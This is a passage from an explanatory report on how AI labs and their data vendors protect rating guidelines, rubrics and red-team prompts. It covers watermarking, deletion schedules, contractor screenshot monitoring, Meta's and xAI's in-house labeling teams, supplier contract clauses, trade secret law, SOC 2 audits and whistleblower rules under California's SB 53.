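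Marking each contractor's copy doesn't prevent a leak, but it may discourage one and show the lab which account to close. It fails if the leaker paraphrases the text, or if two contractors compare copies and remove the differences. It can also implicate an innocent person whose computer someone has hacked. Contractors are supposed to read the guidelines closely, so the small changes in wording might lead them to rate answers differently. Marked copies would also help a company find workers who had gone to the press about bad treatment.

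Marking documents is common security advice, but no lab or vendor appears to have said publicly that it marks its guidelines. OpenAI's supplier terms don't mention it. Some labs may do it without saying so, since marking works better if people don't know to look for it.

### Deletion after delivery

Deleting data limits what a vendor can later leak. OpenAI's *Supplier DPA*, its data protection terms for suppliers, requires a vendor to delete or return OpenAI's data when their agreement ends, with backups deleted on the vendor's normal schedule. The agreement may end years after the vendor delivered a particular dataset. OpenAI can also demand earlier deletion by written request, with a certificate to confirm it. How often it makes such requests is not public.

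Deleting a lab's material sooner reduces how much a thief could steal from a vendor. A vendor that finishes one project a month for a lab and keeps everything for three years holds material from 36 projects. If it deletes each project's material three months after delivery, it holds material from only three.

Vendors may need the files to answer a complaint about quality or settle a dispute over pay, and old rubrics help them build their next product. OpenAI's professional services terms also require subcontractors to retain confidential data for seven years unless the parties agree on another period, though customer data has separate, shorter limits. Deleting a vendor's files also doesn't remove copies that a thief, a contractor or a departing manager has already made.

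### Screenshots as a second store of client material

Mercor requires monitoring software called Insightful on nearly every contract. The software takes a few screenshots an hour while the contractor's timer is running. Scale has used a similar program, Hubstaff, which takes pictures of workers' browsers. According to Qubit, Scale says it uses Hubstaff only to make sure it pays people correctly.

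These screenshots can undo some of the controls described above. In the invented project, a contractor sees 60 prompts and the lab keeps the dataset in its own tool. But if 50 contractors each work 20 hours a week and the software takes four screenshots an hour, the vendor collects 4,000 screenshots a week of prompts, answers and guidelines. Anyone with access to them can reconstruct much of the material the lab had divided among contractors.

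Mercor warns contractors in *Time tracking pay* not to share "screenshots with sensitive client data" outside the company. It also says that human reviewers look at screenshots before it withholds pay, which means more people see the client's work.

The plaintiffs in *Ananthula*, one of the lawsuits over the March 2026 breach, allege that the thieves took such screenshots. Bindley (2026) reports in The Wall Street Journal a further allegation that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients. If it did, a contractor who left another company's project open in a second window could have exposed one lab's material to another. No report describes this happening. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in the suits, and no court has ruled on them.

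A vendor could keep the benefit of monitoring with much less risk. Mercor's contractors have only until the end of the next pay period to dispute a week's hours, so most screenshots are of little use for payroll after two or three weeks. The vendor could delete them then, or blur the text from the start. If contractors work in the lab's own tool, its record of when each one opened and finished a task could replace many of the screenshots.

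### Bringing the work in-house at Meta

A lab can avoid vendors by having its own employees do the work. Meta tried this on an unusual scale in 2026. It created a unit called Applied AI in March, according to Tangermann's *Meta's Super Expensive New AI Team Is Already a Complete Catastrophe*. By June the unit had 6,500 people, including engineers whom Meta had drafted to label data. Stan (2026) describes the resulting anger in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30% of their engineers to this work at about the same time as Meta laid off roughly a tenth of its engineers.

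Secrecy does not seem to have been Meta's main reason for setting up the unit. Meta did so in the month of the Mercor theft, which became public only on the 31st. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited quality in defending a separate program that recorded employees' computer use as training data. In leaked audio of a company meeting, he said models learn from watching smart people, and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire.

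That program, the Model Capability Initiative, showed that data can be badly exposed without leaving the company. From April 2026 it collected keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents from the laptops of Meta's US employees. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an internal security notice in June warned that 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone at Meta. The tables included private conversations, performance data and the full text of prompts. Meta paused the program on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

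Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. It rated the incident SEV 2, two steps below its most serious level, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). But Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, acknowledged that the program had not met the standards in its own privacy review. The data was probably exposed to fewer people than the documents behind Scale's public links, since only Meta's staff could see it.

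None of the reports mentions guidelines or red-team prompts in the tables. The tables could have contained them, because Meta required most employees to take part in the program and some of its engineers were labeling data. If the program recorded a labeler's screen, it would have copied any rubric shown there, as Insightful can at Mercor.

Doing the work in-house removes the vendor's other clients and a layer of managers and file storage, but staff can still set permissions carelessly or change jobs. It may also create new risks. Meta moved engineers from work they had chosen to work that many of them hated. Staff called the unit "the gulag", and recordings and internal documents reached the press. Those leaks were about working conditions, but angry staff could also leak the company's secrets.

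Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* that more than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the tracking program. The program was still suspended two months after the pause, and Meta had said taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected.

### xAI's tutors

xAI has for longer relied on a large team of its own, whose members it calls tutors, to train its chatbot Grok. The team had about 1,500 people before xAI laid off at least 500 of them in September 2025, Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports. It was the company's biggest team. xAI used vendors too, as the projects in Scale's open documents show, so its own staff supplemented outside contractors and did not fully replace them.

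xAI employed its tutors but didn't control all their computers. In July 2025 it told a group of them who hadn't yet received a company device to install Hubstaff on their personal laptops, according to People Matters' *Elon Musk's xAI pushes staff to install surveillance software on personal laptops*. At least one tutor reportedly resigned over the order, and internal messages about it reached Business Insider.

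xAI employed the tutors directly, so it didn't have to wait for a vendor to close their accounts when it laid them off. It cut off their access to its systems after giving them notice, although it promised to pay them until 30 November (Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*). But the layoffs left hundreds of people who knew how xAI trained Grok looking for work, and some of them may have been using their own laptops. xAI was also planning to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger, so it would soon have to show its instructions to many new people.

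## Contracts, trade secret law and security audits

When limits on access fail, a lab has to rely on its contract with the vendor and on the courts. The main contracts between AI labs and data vendors are not public, but Anthropic and Google publish standard terms for suppliers, OpenAI publishes security rules and a code of conduct, and some vendors publish their own terms. A customer as large as Google almost certainly negotiated different terms with Scale AI, so these documents mainly show what each side asks for at the start of negotiations.

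A clause on crowd work in Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) suggests that Anthropic wrote the agreement partly for data vendors. Any separate agreement that a customer has signed with Scale AI takes precedence over Scale AI's *Main Services Agreement* (2024).

### Confidentiality, ownership and reuse

Under Anthropic's terms, a supplier may use Anthropic's confidential information only for the contract and may show it only to people who need it and have a legal duty to keep it secret. The supplier may not share it with "other large language model providers" without Anthropic's consent.

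Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is word for word the same in many places but lacks that line. Instead, it has a clause on "residuals", meaning information that a person "retains in unaided memory without intentionally memorizing". Either side may use residuals for any purpose, as long as it doesn't break its duty not to disclose the other's secrets. Suppose a vendor's manager remembers that a Google rubric took off points for long apologies. The clause seems to let her use that idea elsewhere, but she could hardly write it into another lab's rubric without disclosing it. Google may have changed this wording since January 2024.

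Under its terms, Anthropic also owns whatever the supplier creates in connection with the contract, and that work is Anthropic's confidential information. If these terms governed Surge AI's work, Anthropic owned the list of approved and barred websites that it said it had never seen.

Vendors' own terms are much looser. Scale's customers own the finished data, but Scale may use it and the material they sent to improve its products, "including machine learning models". Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a template from an older data vendor, gives Appen ownership of any finished work whose ownership the contract leaves unclear. By contrast, OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), in a paragraph on AI tools and outside companies, forbids reusing or retaining OpenAI's data or work products, or training models on them.

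It therefore matters whose terms apply. Anthropic's terms cancel anything in a supplier's quote or online terms, while Scale's cancel anything printed on a customer's purchase order. At labs where researchers make their own deals, a researcher in a hurry could click "I agree" on a vendor's website and accept reuse that the lab's lawyers would have refused.

### Conflicts of interest and subcontractors

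Anthropic and Google both ask suppliers to guarantee that they have no "actual or potential conflicts of interest concerning the Services". Mercor has five competing labs among its top customers, so it could hardly give that guarantee if serving a competitor counted as a conflict. The parties presumably read the phrase more narrowly or write an exception into the order. Appen's template allows Appen to do similar work for "direct competitors of Customer". OpenAI's code asks suppliers to disclose and manage conflicts. This suits a vendor with several labs as clients, but it relies on the vendor to recognize a conflict.

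Suppliers to Anthropic and Google need written consent before they subcontract, and they remain liable for their subcontractors' mistakes. Google also expects suppliers to use directly paid employees unless the order permits otherwise. Data vendors rely heavily on freelancers, so Google has probably agreed to exceptions or uses different terms for this work.

These clauses don't bind the makers of open-source software such as LiteLLM, because they usually have no contract with the companies that install it. But OpenAI requires suppliers to assess the risks in the technology they depend on.

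### Meta's purchase under three change-of-control clauses

A change-of-control clause gives a client rights, such as termination, when its supplier's ownership changes. In Anthropic's and Google's standard terms, the clause only requires the supplier to notify them within 30 days after the change. Neither company defines a change of control, though both give a stock purchase as an example. Appen's template lets a customer end the contract if a direct competitor takes control of Appen, but Scale's public terms give customers no such right.

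The three clauses below are invented examples of terms that would let a client terminate its contract. The table shows whether Meta's purchase of a 49% non-voting stake in Scale would trigger each one.

| The client may terminate if | Triggered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acquires more than 50% of the vendor's votes | No | Meta acquired no votes, and 49% would have been too few anyway |
| The vendor sells all or a substantial part of its assets | No | Meta bought shares, and Scale kept its contracts, files and equipment |
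| A competitor named in the contract invests any amount in the vendor | Yes, if the contract names Meta | The size of the stake and its votes make no difference |

The first answer could change if Meta gave Alexandr Wang its voting rights in Scale, as Newcomer's source said it planned to, because Wang might then hold more than half the votes. Scale is private, so its clients might not find out about the transfer.

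A company can't sell its staff as assets, so the second clause would not have covered Wang's move to Meta either. A client worried about departures would need a separate "key person" clause, which gives it rights when named people leave. Based on the public facts, none of the three sample clauses would have helped Virtue AI's clients when its founders joined Meta.

The third clause's usefulness depends on which companies it names. A contract from 2022 could not have named xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, and a list of labs would miss an investor such as Thrive Capital, which has backed OpenAI. A lab could instead write the clause to cover any company that develops large models and any major investor in one, but vendors would resist because it might deter many Silicon Valley investors.

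Large labs may not need any of these clauses. Anthropic's and Google's terms let them leave at any time with written notice if they pay for the work done so far. Similar terms may partly explain how Google could plan to leave Scale so quickly. A smaller customer on Scale's public terms couldn't simply leave while an order was still running.

Notice can also come too late. A supplier that gives notice 30 days after a sale may already have received a month of new red-team prompts under its new owner. Such a delay hardly mattered with Meta's investment, which was front-page news, but it would matter with a small, unpublicized one.

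### Breach notice, audits and liability

Anthropic's terms require suppliers to report a security incident within 48 hours of discovering it, even if they don't yet know what happened. OpenAI sets the same limit for suppliers in general and a 24-hour limit for professional services firms. Mercor wrote in a letter to affected people, which Massachusetts has published, that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded data. It is unclear whether Mercor told its lab clients before it publicly acknowledged the breach on 31 March.

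OpenAI may inspect a supplier's records and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards, and Google may audit relevant records for the same period. Anthropic's standard terms let it examine the finished work but not the supplier's offices. Instead, they require a yearly penetration test by outside experts and logs of who read, changed or deleted protected information. Each log entry must include a user name and IP address and be kept for at least 90 days. A public Google Docs link can't meet that requirement, because Google doesn't log views by people who aren't signed in. A client that had asked Scale or Surge for such a log might have discovered the open files before reporters did.

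The liability clause limits how much the vendor has to pay for losses caused by a leak. Suppose a lab pays a vendor $200,000 a month, and a leak forces the lab to spend $10 million on replacing private tests and retraining a model. Scale's public terms limit its total liability to six months of fees, or $1.2 million. Appen's template sets the limit at twelve months of fees, or $2.4 million, and excludes indirect losses.

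Anthropic's and Google's terms don't cap a vendor's liability for breaches of confidentiality, but the vendor still needs enough money to pay. Google asks suppliers that handle its data to carry at least $1 million of insurance per claim for security and privacy failures. Anthropic's standard insurance list has no equivalent policy, though an individual order can add one. If a claim came to $10 million and insurance covered only $1 million, a small vendor could go bankrupt long before it had paid the remaining $9 million.

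### What counts as a trade secret

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a lab would probably use trade secret law to sue a thief or a competitor that bought stolen rubrics. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. California and most other states have similar laws.

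Failure cases and private test questions fit the definition of a trade secret well, since outsiders can't easily reproduce them. Guidelines fit less clearly, because the law treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper means, and working out a rule by questioning a chatbot would probably qualify. A lab might still bring a contract claim that the questioner broke its terms of use.

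Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. Courts look at whether the owner required confidentiality agreements, restricted access, marked its documents and enforced its own rules. If a lab had required individual logins and checked that the vendor used them, it could argue that an open link was the vendor's failure. It would have a much weaker case if it had known about the open links and kept sending documents.

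A public link can also damage a trade secret claim by ending the secrecy. Once a newspaper prints a rule from the document, that rule is no longer secret, though the rest of the document may still be secret if only a few strangers have opened it.

The lab must also show that the defendant did something wrong. Theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy all count, but opening a web page that has no access controls does not. Someone who learned a secret through a mistake can still be liable if they had reason to know the information was secret. The word "confidential" on Google's Bard manuals would therefore help Google against a competitor who had read and used them, but Google would first have to identify that competitor.

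### What a court can repair

A judge can forbid someone to use or disclose a secret and order them to return documents. The owner can recover its losses and any further profit the other side made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus the owner's legal fees. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have, which could matter if a vendor's old files turn up years later.

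A court order cannot make published guidelines secret again. Damages under trade secret law also cover only the owner's commercial loss and the wrongdoer's gain. If someone used a stolen prompt to get a chatbot's help with a weapon, the victims would have no trade secret claim, and the lab could recover its own costs but not the victims'.

### Contractors and California's non-compete law

Under federal law, a judge can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. California goes further, and section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids most agreements that stop people from practising their profession, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a term that barred an accountant from working for former clients for 18 months.

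That ruling casts doubt on a clause in a 2024 version of Mercor's *Terms of service* that bars contractors, during their engagement and for two years afterwards, from working for any company Mercor introduces them to. The clause mainly protects Mercor's business by discouraging labs from hiring its contractors directly. Another state's law might apply to a contractor living outside California. OpenAI's limit on working for another lab at the same time is easier to defend because it ends with the assignment.

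Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain enforceable in California. Mercor's contractors sign one that also assigns their inventions. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* lets contractors describe a project in general terms but not discuss specifics or suggest that they worked at a client. Such rules probably discourage careless posts, but a lab could recover little of a large loss from someone who had earned a few thousand dollars on the project.

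### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

Few labs can inspect every vendor themselves, so they often rely on outside auditors. OpenAI requires suppliers to have a yearly independent review, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on the description and the controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. For example, if the company has promised to remove departing workers' access within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when the company closed their accounts.

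Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include the separate confidentiality criteria and which systems the auditor examines. A vendor could earn a clean report on its labeling platform while its managers kept every client's guidelines in a Google Drive that the auditor never saw. The report also covers a past period, so a client can't use it to rule out more recent mistakes.

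An audit is worth even less if the auditor didn't do the work. A whistleblower has accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation, of fabricating SOC 2 reports, writing conclusions before anyone had reviewed the evidence, and sending clients to auditors who approved whatever they received. According to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, Delve had issued LiteLLM's certifications for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Captain Compliance treats the whistleblower's accusations as established, but no court is known to have ruled on them.

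At least one suit over the Mercor breach names Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and LiteLLM. Others don't, including *Deboni v. Mercor*, one of the first, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Delve didn't run LiteLLM's systems or Mercor's, so its alleged part in the breach is indirect. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that the certifications were false, and that an honest review would have led LiteLLM to fix the weakness the attackers used. Even an honest SOC 2 review might not have covered LiteLLM's automated release system in enough detail to find that weakness.

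Mercor's letter raises a further problem for the claim against Delve. In March Mercor blamed the LiteLLM attack, but in the letter it blames malware in a "widely used code scanning tool". That description fits Trivy, the scanner through which the attackers reached LiteLLM, much better than LiteLLM itself. Mercor may have been simplifying a complicated attack, but if the intruders reached Mercor directly through the scanner, LiteLLM's certifications had little to do with the breach.

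LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it has published a new report and is working with Vanta, another compliance company, to renew its certifications. Switching to Vanta doesn't prove the accusations against Delve, since any company in LiteLLM's position would want a certificate that nobody questioned.

### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Confidentiality rules that protect a lab's failure cases could also hide illegal conduct. Under US trade secret law, the U.S. Code section *Exceptions to prohibitions* grants immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also covers including a trade secret in a court filing under seal.

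The immunity covers vendors' contractors. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, a term that here includes contractors and consultants, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. An employer that leaves out the notice can't collect extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the worker.

The protection has large gaps, and National Law Review describes several of them. It doesn't cover talking to the press, so the contractors who told Business Insider about Scale's open files could not have relied on it. It doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence. It also applies only to trade secrets, so someone can have less protection for disclosing a document that is embarrassing but has no competitive value than for disclosing a trade secret. A contractor who thinks a lab's suicide guidelines are dangerous but lawful has no violation to report.

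California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It forbids developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A freelance rater at Mercor is not an employee of the developer, and even most of the developer's own engineers would fall outside the definition.

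A state panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to doing so. It would have barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing employees who reported certain dangers, according to the California Legislature's summary. That would have covered a vendor's employees, though perhaps not its freelancers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post workers' rights.

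OpenAI's supplier code covers more people than SB 53 does. Suppliers must provide reporting channels for subcontracted, remote and platform workers, and may not discourage anyone from going directly to OpenAI or the government. They may not retaliate against someone who reports in good faith. But the code is a rule between OpenAI and its suppliers, so if a vendor dropped a contractor for complaining, OpenAI could act against the vendor, but the contractor probably couldn't enforce the code in court.

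### What regulators require of vendors' security

Rules on AI security mostly concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring, so it makes sense to protect them first. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their cybersecurity measures for protecting weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law doesn't require them to do the same for guidelines or red-team prompts held by a vendor.

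The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also concentrates its security measures on models, the infrastructure that runs them, and people with access to unreleased weights. A vendor's contractors normally use a model through an interface and never hold its weights, so the strictest measures seldom apply to them. The labs' own safety frameworks have largely followed the same approach. When Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it said the security measures were meant to make weights harder to steal.

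A lab could still decide that its general security duties cover vendors, and labs such as OpenAI already set security rules for suppliers by contract. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury but not a theft of test questions, so a lab that lost its private safety tests through a vendor would usually have nothing to report. Privacy law required Mercor to write to people whose personal information the thieves had downloaded, but no comparable law required it to tell the public whose rubrics they took.
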